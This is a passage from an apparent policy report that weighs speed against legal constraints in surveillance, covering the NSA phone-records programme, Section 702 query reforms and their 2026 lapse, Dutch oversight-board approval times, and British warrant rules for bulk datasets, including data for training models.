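The NSA moved faster than DARPA because it had to persuade only a small circle of people. According to an internal history by the NSA's inspector general, the agency's director, Michael Hayden, told the head of the CIA soon after the September 11 attacks that he could do nothing more within his existing authorities. President Bush authorised the programme in a secret order on 4 October 2001, and two days later Hayden briefed about 80 employees who would carry it out. A few members of Congress and the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard about the programme, but neither Congress nor the court had to approve it.

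Under the order, the NSA intercepted some international calls and emails and collected records of phone and internet traffic in bulk. In the later years of the phone program, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

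An analyst could start a search only from a "seed", a phone number for which one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on for three "hops". If each number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single seed would lead to a million numbers at the third hop alone.

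### From letters to a secret court order

At first the companies helped without a court order. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a blogger's notes on a leaked inspector general's report, quotes from letters telling the companies that the president had authorised the request and the attorney general had concurred. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception of calls and emails. The phone companies also grew uneasy about sharing call records, which USA Today reporters were already investigating.

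The government therefore sought an order compelling the companies to help. On 24 May 2006 the court issued one under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could find the few useful ones only by searching them all. The order came just as the companies began to doubt whether to keep helping voluntarily, and collection continued without a day's interruption.

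The order also set limits, including the rule on seeds, a five-year cap on storage and a log of every analyst's access. It protected the companies legally and kept the programme going for nine more years, which fits the legal half of the durability argument. But its foundations were weak, because the judge gave no written reasons and Congress had renewed Section 215 two months earlier without publicly discussing this use. No judge published an explanation until August 2013, after the programme had leaked.

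President Bush stopped the parallel collection of internet records in March 2004 after Justice Department lawyers questioned its legal basis, and the court approved a new version in July. The gap of about four months is one of the few measured delays caused by legal trouble in this field.

The fast start caused compliance problems later. In January 2009, officials found that an automated "alert list" was comparing incoming phone records with nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the reasonable suspicion test. The NSA had built the system before the court's rules existed and had described it inaccurately to the court. Its engineers failed to repair the software, so the agency shut down the list but continued the main programme.

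### Exposure and the argument over value

On 5 June 2013, The Guardian revealed the telephone records program, using documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken. That December, an expert group appointed by President Obama concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the telephone records programme, partly because records of everyone's calls could not all be relevant to an investigation. It also found that the programme had "minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". With access to classified files, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably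 helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. The programme's main uses were to supply extra leads about known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and to show that foreign plots had no American connection.

The board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value, according to *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, written by two later members. The seven-year count also leaves out the programme's first years, so it doesn't show whether the fast start helped in late 2001, when officials feared another attack.

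### The USA FREEDOM Act and the replacement system

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. On 2 June President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November. The phone companies then kept the records. The NSA needed the FISA court's approval for each search term, and received records up to two hops from it.

The NSA continued to receive large volumes of phone records. The government counted 151 million records from 42 targets in 2016 and 534 million from 40 targets in 2017. The trade publication FCW reported more than 434 million from 11 targets in 2018, an average of about 39 million per target, though some were duplicates.

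In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had collected under the system since 2015, because the companies had sent some data it had no right to receive. The privacy lawyer Greg Nojeim told FCW that a single bad record at the first hop can bring in a huge number of bad records at the second. The NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. That summer the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the agency had weighed the system's intelligence value against its costs and compliance problems, but he still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently in case the tool became useful again. The authority expired on 15 March 2020.

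### Why each programme ended

A program could have ended because it lost legitimacy, had little value, or ran into technical or compliance trouble. The bulk collection of internet records is a useful comparison because the NSA ended it in 2011, while it was still secret.

| Programme and ending | Lost legitimacy | Low value | Technical or compliance trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA, 2003 | Strong: press criticism and action by Congress | Plausible: experts doubted the method | Weak: some tools crashed in NSA tests, but Congress acted on other grounds |
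| Bulk internet records, 2011 | None: the public did not know | Strong: the NSA judged the value limited | Strong: serious breaches of court orders |
| Bulk phone records, 2015 | Strong: Congress acted after the leak | Strong, though the oversight board split | Partial: the 2009 breaches had not ended it |
| Revised phone records, 2019 | Weak: Congress had approved it openly | Strong | Strong |

The bulk phone records programme had produced little for years and had broken the court's rules, but it ended only after the public found out about it, so exposure probably mattered. Its low value also made it easy to give up. The Snowden documents revealed collection under Section 702 in the same week, but Congress later renewed that law because the agencies could make a much stronger case for its usefulness.

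The bulk phone collection ran for about 14 years, from October 2001 to November 2015, and the public did not know about it for nearly 12 of them. In the worked example of the trade-off, an unconstrained programme that lasts about 15 years on average is worth roughly as much as the constrained one. One case cannot establish an average, but this one gives little support to the idea that secret programmes collapse quickly. The public, more limited replacement ran for just over three years. TIA lasted about 20 months as a DARPA project, and its successors at the NSA continued for at least two more years.

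Both versions of the program produced so little that the replacement's shorter life reflects the limited value of phone records more than the effect of civil-liberties limits. Advocates of speed could blame the constraint, however, since the errors arose from records that passed through the companies' systems. After 2019, investigators could still get a suspect's call records with an ordinary subpoena or court order, as the FBI had done all along.

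### Encryption after 2013

The Snowden disclosures also changed how technology firms built their products. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Google had already sped up its plans to encrypt its links. Yahoo promised in November to encrypt its own, and Microsoft announced similar plans in December. In September 2014 Apple released phone software that prevented the company from unlocking customers' phones for the police. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which ensures that only the sender and the recipient can read messages, for about a billion users.

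That month James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that the disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. This is the closest thing to an official estimate of the damage, but Clapper had reason to emphasize it, and the calculation behind the figure is not public. Encryption was already spreading before 2013, and Apple had used it for messages since 2011. Firms also wanted protection against criminals and foreign spies, a security benefit that Clapper's figure leaves out.

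This kind of encryption affected the interception of content but not the phone archive, since a phone company still has to know which number called which. A court can order a firm to hand over what it holds, but a firm that loses trust in the government can redesign its products to hold less. The lost access is also harder to replace than a research sponsor, because WhatsApp cannot read messages it has no key for, even under a new contract or court order. Other consequences came from abroad, where European courts struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

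## Section 702: search limits, a lapsed law and continued collection

Section 702 survived the Snowden disclosures and has since become one of the best-documented cases of a security service working under tighter rules, though little of its history involves AI. Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI, the courts and Congress restricted how agents may search the data, while collection continued at full scale. This makes it easier to see how much the search rules hindered the FBI than it would be in a programme that ended. Congress still let the law lapse in June 2026.

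### From a yearly certification to a search

Congress passed Section 702, which obliges American companies to hand over foreigners' messages, in 2008. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) explains the process. The board's staff wrote it, and the board, which had lost its quorum, did not vote on it. There are four steps:

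1. **Certification.** Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve categories of intelligence, together with the rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting information about Americans. The current categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The court does not approve individual targets.
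2. **Targeting.** Analysts choose foreigners abroad who are likely to have intelligence in one of those categories, and list their email addresses or phone numbers. They targeted about 350,000 people in 2025. They may not target Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States.
3. **Directives.** The Attorney General and the Director send written orders to communications companies, which must hand over the targets' messages.
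4. **Storage and search.** The NSA and the FBI collect the data, and the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search parts of it. The FBI can search only data on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations, about 3% of all targets in 2025.

The collected data includes messages Americans write to a target. A U.S.-person query searches that data using a term that identifies an American or a U.S. resident, such as a name or phone number. The term can also be a company's name. Under the FBI's rules, a search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make finding it likely, and be narrow enough to avoid returning much else.

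The main dispute is whether these searches need a warrant. The government argues that a search collects nothing new because the agencies already hold the messages lawfully. Critics reply that the FBI would need a warrant to intercept an American's messages directly, but can read some of them without one by searching the stored messages. Three federal appeals courts have upheld the incidental collection of Americans' messages. But in a decision released in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches in one terrorism case.

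### Improper searches and the first reforms

Few search violations were known in the law's early years. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches found a growing number of violations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Some agents misunderstood the legal test and searched for whole groups of people to see whether anything bad turned up, without a reason to suspect each one. A "batch job" tool, which runs many searches at once under a single justification, could turn one mistake into thousands of violations.

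In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's search rules, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring agents to record a justification before reading the results of a U.S.-person query, but it let them pick one from a drop-down menu. Violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 Justice Department lawyers reported improper searches on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

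Many of the violations were accidental. The FBI had set its search systems to include Section 702 data unless an agent opted out, so that nobody would miss a sign of a threat. Agents looking for something else searched Americans' messages without knowing it. In the summer of 2021 the FBI made agents opt in instead and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches. That autumn it began requiring agents to write an explanation for a search rather than choose one from a menu. In 2022 it required senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists, and in 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for careless searches.

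### The 2024 renewal

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years on 20 April 2024 in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). Much of the act turned the FBI's own reforms into law. Its main rules on searches are:

- **Prior approval.** A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must approve every U.S.-person query beforehand, except when a life may be at risk. Searches on politicians, political organisations and journalists need the approval of the FBI's deputy director, and political appointees may not take part in approving such searches.
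- **Written justification.** The agent must write down the specific facts that make a useful result likely before running the search.
- **Audit.** The Justice Department must review every U.S.-person query within 180 days.
- **Limits on criminal searches.** The FBI may not search only for evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet its duties in court cases.

The House nearly went further, but an amendment requiring a warrant for most U.S.-person queries failed in a 212–212 tie. RISAA also expanded the agencies' powers by adding drug trafficking to the purposes of collection and widening the definition of the companies that must help. Some of its safeguards were temporary. The duty to audit every query was due to end by 20 April 2026, when the law itself would expire.

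### What the published counts measure

The US intelligence agencies publish the number of U.S.-person queries that the FBI runs each year, counted from December to November.

| Year | U.S.-person queries | Change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% | One cyber investigation used huge batch jobs; the FBI reversed the default setting in the summer |
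| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | First full year of the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | New penalties; approval for every batch job from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | RISAA in force from 20 April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | The FBI began counting a type of search that it had not recorded before |

The 2021 figure is a poor baseline. One user's batch jobs on possible American victims of a single Russian cyber threat accounted for almost all searches in the first half of that year. A speed advocate who says the rules cut searches by 99.8% is therefore measuring from an unusual peak, at a time when agents often searched the data by accident. Searches fell by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021, when the FBI reversed the default and introduced approval for large batch jobs. Many of the searches those changes removed were unintended, so losing them did little harm.

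The counts also differ in whether they include repeated searches. The table counts each search term once, even if an agent searches it five times. An older count for 2021 is higher, at about 3.39 million, probably because it includes repeats. Justice Department lawyers auditing RISAA's first year counted 9,089 U.S.-person queries, including repeats, while the published figure for most of the same period is 5,518. The FBI can count only the U.S.-person searches that its agents label correctly. In a review of 10,667 searches labelled as foreign, the lawyers found 64 that involved Americans.

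Up to half of the increase in FBI searches in 2025 may have been unrelated to intelligence work. Searches for evidence of a crime, which the FBI is still allowed to run to meet its disclosure duties in court cases, rose from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, though the later figure includes repeats. The rebound is therefore weak evidence that agents have become less afraid of searching.

### Better compliance, for reasons that are hard to separate

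Searches now break the rules much less often. In the audit of RISAA's first year, the lawyers found 127 violations among 9,089 searches, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Only 68 of the violations failed the legal test for a search. In 37 of those, the agent had mistyped a term, in 18 the agent lacked enough facts to justify the search, and in 13 the agent had left out a restriction that should have applied, such as limiting the search to one type of case. Most of the remaining violations were searches that met the legal test but lacked a lawyer's approval, and nearly half of these took place in the first two months after the approval rule took effect.

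Of the searches the lawyers reviewed, 9.4% failed the legal test in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. These rates come from samples of FBI offices, so one person can distort them. Between December 2023 and May 2024 the error rate was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also relied on the department's own lawyers to decide which searches were lawful, and it had only one year of data since RISAA.

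The office found that the new default, lawyers' approval and written justifications had all probably helped, but it did not try to measure their separate effects because the FBI had made so many changes within a few years. The effect is clearest for batch jobs, which caused tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for all batch jobs in September 2023, the lawyers found only two batch searches that failed the legal test.

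### What the limits may have cost the FBI

FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general's office that they were worried about the falling number of searches. They feared that agents were avoiding searches they ought to run and that the FBI might miss a threat as a result. They gave three explanations. Agents have to write a justification and fill in a long form for a lawyer, they get tired of answering auditors' questions afterwards, and they fear punishment for an honest mistake. Some call this punishment "FISA jail", after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702. Witnesses thought that users sometimes decide a search isn't worth the effort, especially since many searches return nothing.

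The evidence for this is second-hand. Witnesses who ran searches said they had heard of reluctant colleagues, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied why the numbers fell. The fear of punishment also seems greater than the risk. The FBI judged more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six, although some employees waited months for a decision.

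A missed search could still matter a great deal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff describe a 2023 case in which the FBI found a US-based terrorist who had picked out infrastructure sites inside the country. Searches of Section 702 data helped agents follow his plans as he moved between communications platforms, and they disrupted the plot less than a month after first identifying him. In that case, a delay of a few weeks could have been disastrous. Neither the staff nor the inspector general's office names a plot that succeeded because an agent failed to search.

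An agent who decides against a search leaves no record, so the intelligence lost this way is hard to see. Investigators could look for it by taking a random sample of closed terrorism and espionage cases, running the searches that agents skipped, and checking whether the collected data held something useful at the time. Without such a study, the fall in searches measures only reduced use, and nobody knows how much intelligence was lost.

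The FBI itself added to the burden. RISAA lets trained supervisors approve most U.S.-person queries, but the FBI allows only lawyers to do so, and its leaders recently decided to keep that rule for now. The act requires one audit of each query, but until at least late 2025 both the Justice Department and the FBI's own auditors checked every one. The FBI's main search system, which users called "antiquated" and "clunky", is too old for engineers to build the approval forms into it. A better system would make the same rules easier to follow. Lawyers in one medium-sized field office approve every search of the data, including foreign ones, and told the inspector general's office that the work was manageable.

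Searches on politicians and journalists were slower, with some requests waiting weeks or months for the deputy director's approval. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several, sometimes because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way.

The court's review of new uses also took time. In December 2024 the government asked to start collecting on drug trafficking. The court rejected part of the NSA and CIA rules in February 2025 because they did not protect Americans' information well enough, then approved a corrected version on 9 April, 48 days after the rejection. The government had taken about eight months after RISAA to file the request. Approval of an earlier plan for the NSA to check foreign travellers against the data took longer, from October 2021, when it was first proposed, to April 2023, though the government may have spent some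 of that time revising the proposal.

None of these rules seems to have made the collected data less useful to the government as a whole. NSA reporting from Section 702 contributed to 59% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2024 and 63% in 2025, while the FBI's searches were near their lowest level. These figures are reassuring about collection but are weak evidence about the FBI's work, since the briefing draws mostly on foreigners' messages. They also come from the agencies that want to keep the law, and an article counts even if Section 702 supplied only a small part of it.

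### Searches that nobody recorded

The published counts leave out a type of search that FBI agents had been able to run since 2014. After an ordinary search, an agent could open a list of the people who had been in contact with a target, select one, and read that person's messages. The system treated this as sorting the results. It did not prompt the agent for a justification or a lawyer's approval when the person was an American, and it kept no record.

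Justice Department lawyers noticed the tool in August 2024 and told the surveillance court. In February 2025 they concluded that each use counted as a new search under the law, and the FBI switched the tool off. It later restored a version that records every use and applies the normal rules. Nobody can say how often agents had used the old version or how many Americans they had selected.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a prominent critic of warrantless searches, argues that the official counts are incomplete. The oversight board's staff answer that the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. That is a fair point about what agents could see, but it is less convincing about the rules on Americans, because an agent could search for a foreigner, which needs no lawyer's approval, and then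 use the filter to pick out an American's messages. Under RISAA, a lawyer was meant to check that second step.

The downward trend may still hold despite the missing searches, since the tool existed throughout the years in the table. The missing searches would distort the trend if agents used the tool more as the formal rules tightened, but nobody can check this without records. The episode also supports the case for outside scrutiny. The tool ran for about ten years, and the people who questioned it were lawyers from outside the FBI who happened to see agents use it while visiting field offices.

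### AI and the stored messages

The public record describes AI in this programme mainly as a possible aid to compliance. The FBI's auditors commissioned a "Query Assistant", which rates the risk that a proposed search breaks the rules and explains the rating before an agent runs the search. Its developers were exploring whether machine learning could help agents write better justifications. In 2023 the oversight board had recommended machine learning to support audits. A government study in May 2025 found that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce software within a year that would monitor searches almost as they happened. The unclassified staff report describes no AI system that reads or sorts the collected messages, though a classified version went to Congress.

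The search rules would still limit such a system. An AI agent that followed up leads on its own might run hundreds of searches an hour, and each search on an American would need a lawyer's approval. The FBI defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" data, which fits a typed name better than a model asked to summarise everything in a set of messages. The filter dispute involved a similar question, and the lawyers took about six months to settle it for a simple drop-down list.

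### How the law lapsed

RISAA's two-year term ran out in April 2026. Congress moved the deadline to June but could not agree on a longer renewal. On 11 June a House vote to extend the law failed 198 to 218, and Section 702 expired the next day.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law allows it until the court's current certification runs out. The court had approved a one-year certification in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, so the agencies can collect until March 2027. Lawmakers had warned for years about the danger of letting the law expire, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported a debate over what a lapse would mean in practice. The annual certification let Congress miss its deadline without an immediate loss of intelligence, which also reduced the pressure on it to act.

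Several disputes contributed to the defeat. Members who wanted a warrant requirement had lost by a single vote in 2024 and had little reason to accept another renewal without one. Opposition to President Trump's appointment of Bill Pulte, his housing finance regulator, also contributed, as did some members' other demands. The vote count doesn't show how many members each dispute influenced. The Pulte appointment and the other demands may explain why the law lapsed in June rather than later, but the argument over warrants is much older and continued after the vote.

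Events in November suggest that reform was the more lasting obstacle. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, reported that Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had improved the prospects for privacy reforms. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the law, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and other must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026). That month the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and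 the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

The evidence for the durability argument is mixed. The reforms of 2021 to 2023 probably helped the law through its 2024 renewal, since Congress wrote many of them into the act and a warrant rule would have passed with one more vote. But the FBI's compliance was far better in 2026 than in 2024, and the law lapsed anyway. Good compliance could not satisfy members who thought the rules were too weak. A speed advocate could add that the sunset is itself a constraint, and that it put a major source of intelligence at risk over disputes that had little to do with FBI searches. The sunset has also given Congress repeated chances to tighten the rules, and so far the lapse has reduced collection only a little.

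### Why the companies keep handing over the data

Section 702 depends on compelling companies to cooperate. In 2007, under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, Yahoo refused to obey the government's directives and challenged them in the surveillance court. It lost in 2008 and began to comply after the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day. An appeals court later upheld the directives.

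Companies are less dependable when their legal duty is in doubt. In April 2024, hours before Section 702 was due to expire, two large communications providers told the government they would stop complying, the Associated Press reported. The government already had a court certification that it believed would let collection continue for another year, as it has in 2026. Congress renewed the law almost at once, so nobody found out whether the companies would have followed through.

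Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and providers are still legally required to obey existing directives. Directives and challenges to them are usually secret, so a refusal by one company might not become public. Judging by the history, providers comply mainly to avoid penalties rather than because they consent, and public trust in the programme has little effect on compliance as long as the legal duty is clear.

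The government lost one provider's help in 2022, when the surveillance court held that a company that had received a directive did not fit the legal definition of a communications provider and so could not be compelled. The government appealed and lost in 2023. Congress then widened the definition in RISAA, and the Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in that case. The oversight board's staff report that the department says it has kept the promise. Replacing the lost authority took between about 16 and 28 months, which was slower than the transfer of Total Information Awareness tools to the NSA and close to the two-year break-even point in the trade-off model. The loss came from a gap in the statute, though, and a civil-liberties limit on searches would not have prevented it.

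If Congress does not act before March 2027, the agencies will have to find substitutes for the whole programme. They could use the older part of the surveillance act, under which a judge must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. With some 350,000 targets, judges would have to decide nearly a thousand cases a day, and many targets would not meet the test. The agencies could also intercept communications abroad under the president's own authority, without help from American companies. But this would not reach everything those companies store, and encryption prevents the agencies from reading much of what the companies transmit.

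## How much approval rules delay intelligence services: the Netherlands and Britain

The FBI's figures show how often agents searched Section 702 data after the rules tightened, but nobody recorded how long they waited for approval. Figures on waiting times do exist for the Netherlands and Britain. Intelligence services in both countries complained that they were losing operations because of approval rules, and both parliaments loosened the rules in 2024. These two cases are the strongest evidence for the speed position. The British case involves AI directly, because the rules covered data for training models. The Dutch case is mostly about interception and hacking, which supply the data that security AI works on.

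### A Dutch law that voters rejected

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. A 2017 act gave both the power to intercept internet traffic in bulk from fibre-optic cables. Opponents called it the "dragnet law", and a group of students collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum. In March 2018, 49.4% of voters rejected the act and 46.5% supported it, while the rest cast blank votes. The government still brought the act into force that May, but promised that the services would use their powers in as targeted a way as possible. Parliament later wrote that requirement into the law.

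The services kept their legal authority despite public disapproval, but the disapproval led to a targeting requirement that later became one of their main complaints.

The act also created an independent board, the TIB, which checks each use of a special power, such as a phone tap or a hack, before it starts. Two of its three members have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. After a minister gives permission, the board decides whether that permission is lawful, and its ruling is binding. It considers whether the power is necessary, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim, whether a milder power would do, whether the use is targeted enough, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months, and the board also checks every renewal. A separate body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after an operation.

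### One week for most requests

The TIB handled a record 4,445 requests in 2024, over 30% more than the year before, but its chair wrote in the annual report that it had incurred no delays (TIB, 2025). In 2025 it handled 4,615 requests and dealt with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission, according to its report for that year. In the trade-off model, a week's wait reduces the value of a capability by only about 1%, even at the high discount rate of 0.5.

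Refusals are also rare. The board ruled 206 permissions unlawful in 2025, or 4.5%, up from 3.6% in 2024. In nearly 70% of these cases, the service submitted an amended request, often for a narrower use of the power, and the board approved it. Sixty requests, 1.3% of the total, were never approved. Some of these concerned people or companies who were not under suspicion but may hold information about a target. Others were for preparations to collect bulk data later.

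The board considered over 25% of refusals for the AIVD and about 15% for the MIVD avoidable, because the services' requests left out required information or described the intrusion incompletely. It linked some of these mistakes to the AIVD's decision to do less legal checking before sending requests.

A service that can't wait may use an urgent procedure. The minister gives permission orally, the operation starts at once, and the board reviews it afterwards. This procedure accounted for 5.7% of requests in 2023, 4.8% in 2024 and 2.9% in 2025. If the services often missed opportunities because of the weekly wait, they would probably be using the procedure more. But in July 2024 both overseers pressed the services to file urgent requests promptly, and closer scrutiny may have discouraged some staff from using the procedure.

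The one-week figure measures only the board's part of the process, not the time a service spends preparing a request or the time the ministry takes to sign it. It also leaves out operations that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal, a gap the FBI's search counts share.

### Five years to tap a cable

Cable interception took far longer. The services gained the legal power in May 2018 but began intercepting cable traffic for actual investigations only in 2023.

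Before they intercept traffic for an investigation, the services take short samples to find out which streams are useful. The 2017 act required them to justify this sampling separately for each customer's channel on the cable. They objected that the rule was circular, since they could not know which channels were useful until they had sampled them. They also complained that they could need repeated approvals to follow hackers who work for foreign states. These hackers route their attacks through other people's computers and switch computers often, and each switch could require a new approval.

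An official evaluation commission under Renée Jones-Bos, a former diplomat, largely agreed in January 2021. It found that approval before an operation was poorly suited to fast cyber operations and bulk interception, and it recommended more binding control during operations and a right of appeal against the board. The Netherlands Court of Audit added that spring that ministers had introduced the act without properly testing its demands on the services, and that compliance was using up capacity they needed for operations. So poor preparation accounts for some of the five years, though nobody has worked out how much.

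In the trade-off model, a five-year delay removes about 22% of a capability's value at a discount rate of 0.05 and 92% at 0.5. The Dutch loss also depends on how much useful information cable interception would have produced, and so far it has produced little. In 2025 the services intercepted at more access points and assigned larger teams to the work, but the TIB wrote that the amount of data they collected seemed out of proportion to the relevant information it had produced. Cable interception was about as useful as a targeted hack in some investigations, but in others it seemed to produce nothing while other sources moved the investigation forward.

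A speed advocate could borrow Hegseth's point about learning by use and reply that the 2025 results may have been poor because the services were still beginners, when they could have started in 2018. If so, yields will rise over the next few years, and the board's annual reports should show whether they do.

### The temporary act and its side effects

The Dutch parliament responded with a temporary act, which took effect on 1 July 2024. It covers investigations into countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands, and it makes four main changes:

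- For some steps, such as adding a known target's new address to a running hack or tap, the TIB no longer has to approve beforehand. The CTIVD checks them during and after the operation instead, and it can now give binding orders.
- The services no longer have to meet the targeting requirement when they sample cable traffic.
- Ministers can appeal against the TIB's rulings to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.
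- The TIB gains a legal basis for checking one more technique, the live collection of data about who is communicating with whom.

The new act has so far had its clearest effect on cable interception. Since late October 2024 the services have sampled more streams, and more kinds of stream, than the 2017 act allowed. They have otherwise made little use of the new act, which applied to 70 requests in 2025, or 1.5% of the total. The board rejected three of them, all from the MIVD.

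The defence minister appealed against one of those rulings and won in May 2025. The board had misunderstood how far the permission reached and how the service would reduce the data, and the court told it to decide again. Because a court can now annul the board's rulings, it has to write out every legal element in them, including those that raise no problem. This lengthened the review in a small number of operations under the temporary act. The board reported that waits for other requests had not increased.

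In one case, the temporary act nearly interrupted an operation that had been running for years. A service applied to renew the operation under that act, and the board saw that it would have to refuse. To keep the operation running during an appeal, the board suggested that the service also apply under the 2017 act. The board immediately approved the request under the 2017 act and rejected the one under the temporary act.

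The part of the act closest to AI covers automated analysis of metadata (records about messages, not their content) from bulk interception. It was still not in use by late 2025 because the services and the two overseers disagreed about what the 2017 act already covers. The delay came from unclear law rather than from an approval rule.

In a December 2025 letter to parliament on the first experience with the act, the interior and defence ministers wrote that they could not yet say conclusively whether it had achieved its aim, but they expected it to help (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The TIB also thought it was too early to tell. In June 2026, two members of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, proposed letting the services use "positive filtering", which keeps only traffic that matches set characteristics, in investigations under the 2017 act too. They noted in their motion that neither overseer objected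 (Tweede Kamer, 2026). A permanent reform, which would replace the two overseers with one, is due in the summer of 2028.

### Britain's rules on bulk personal datasets

A bulk personal dataset is a collection of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. Phone directories, passport records and travel data are examples. Britain's three intelligence agencies are MI5, which works mainly at home, MI6, which works mainly abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. All three have long used such datasets to identify suspects and potential agents.

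Under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset. A minister must issue the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve it, a process known as the double lock. A class warrant covers a type of dataset, but more sensitive data needs a specific warrant. Part 7 does not control how agencies acquire data, and it does not apply to police forces, other government departments or companies. An agency could therefore need a warrant to keep a set of web pages that any student may download.

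In January 2023 the Home Office, which wanted to relax the rules, asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, for an independent review. Anderson had examined the case for bulk powers in 2016. He and two colleagues spent long periods inside the agencies, questioned operational teams and read classified papers. Anderson (2023) reported in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that the system was logical enough on paper but cumbersome in practice, especially at MI5.

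Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of over three months to get a new class or specific warrant, counted from identifying the dataset to judicial approval. This is not comparable with the Dutch week, because it includes all the agency's own preparation. Adding a dataset to an existing class warrant was much quicker. The agencies described the double lock itself as "reasonably efficient". Most of the time went on work that the act requires before and after the double lock. Staff had to examine each dataset for sensitive material, often by hand, build special systems to store it, and record why each use was necessary.

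Some of the delay was ordinary bureaucracy. MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its own procedures, without a change in the law. If that was achievable, the law accounted for perhaps six or seven weeks of the three months.

### Training data that needs a warrant

The rules were particularly ill-suited to machine learning. Developers need large, varied training data, and they swap one dataset for another to see which gives a fairer or more accurate model. An agency had to find out whether a dataset held sensitive personal material before it could apply for the right warrant. This was slow or impossible for standard training sets, which contain unsorted text from billions of web pages. Commercial partners could train on the same text without these steps.

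The agencies told Anderson that the delays could eliminate the advantage of a new model, or lead developers to train it on less data than it needed. They also said that talented data scientists were baffled by having to spend months getting a warrant for standard open-source data, which made them harder to recruit and keep.

The rules did not stop GCHQ's researchers from using bulk personal datasets to build a search model that finds key words in English and a foreign language at the same time, so an analyst can sort documents without knowing the language. MI5 said that such data could also help it train software to detect firearms in images. The public version of the review has no figures on how much better or earlier these models would have been under lighter rules.

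The agencies' evidence about their partners is the hardest to reconcile with the view that limits make capability last by reassuring those partners. Anderson heard that data providers were losing interest in working with the agencies because they would have to apply the Part 7 safeguards as well as ordinary data protection law. Overseas, agency staff sometimes shared a room with Ministry of Defence personnel who lawfully held a useful dataset. The military could not transfer it to the agency's terminal without a warrant, and the agency's officers could not ask the military to search it for them.

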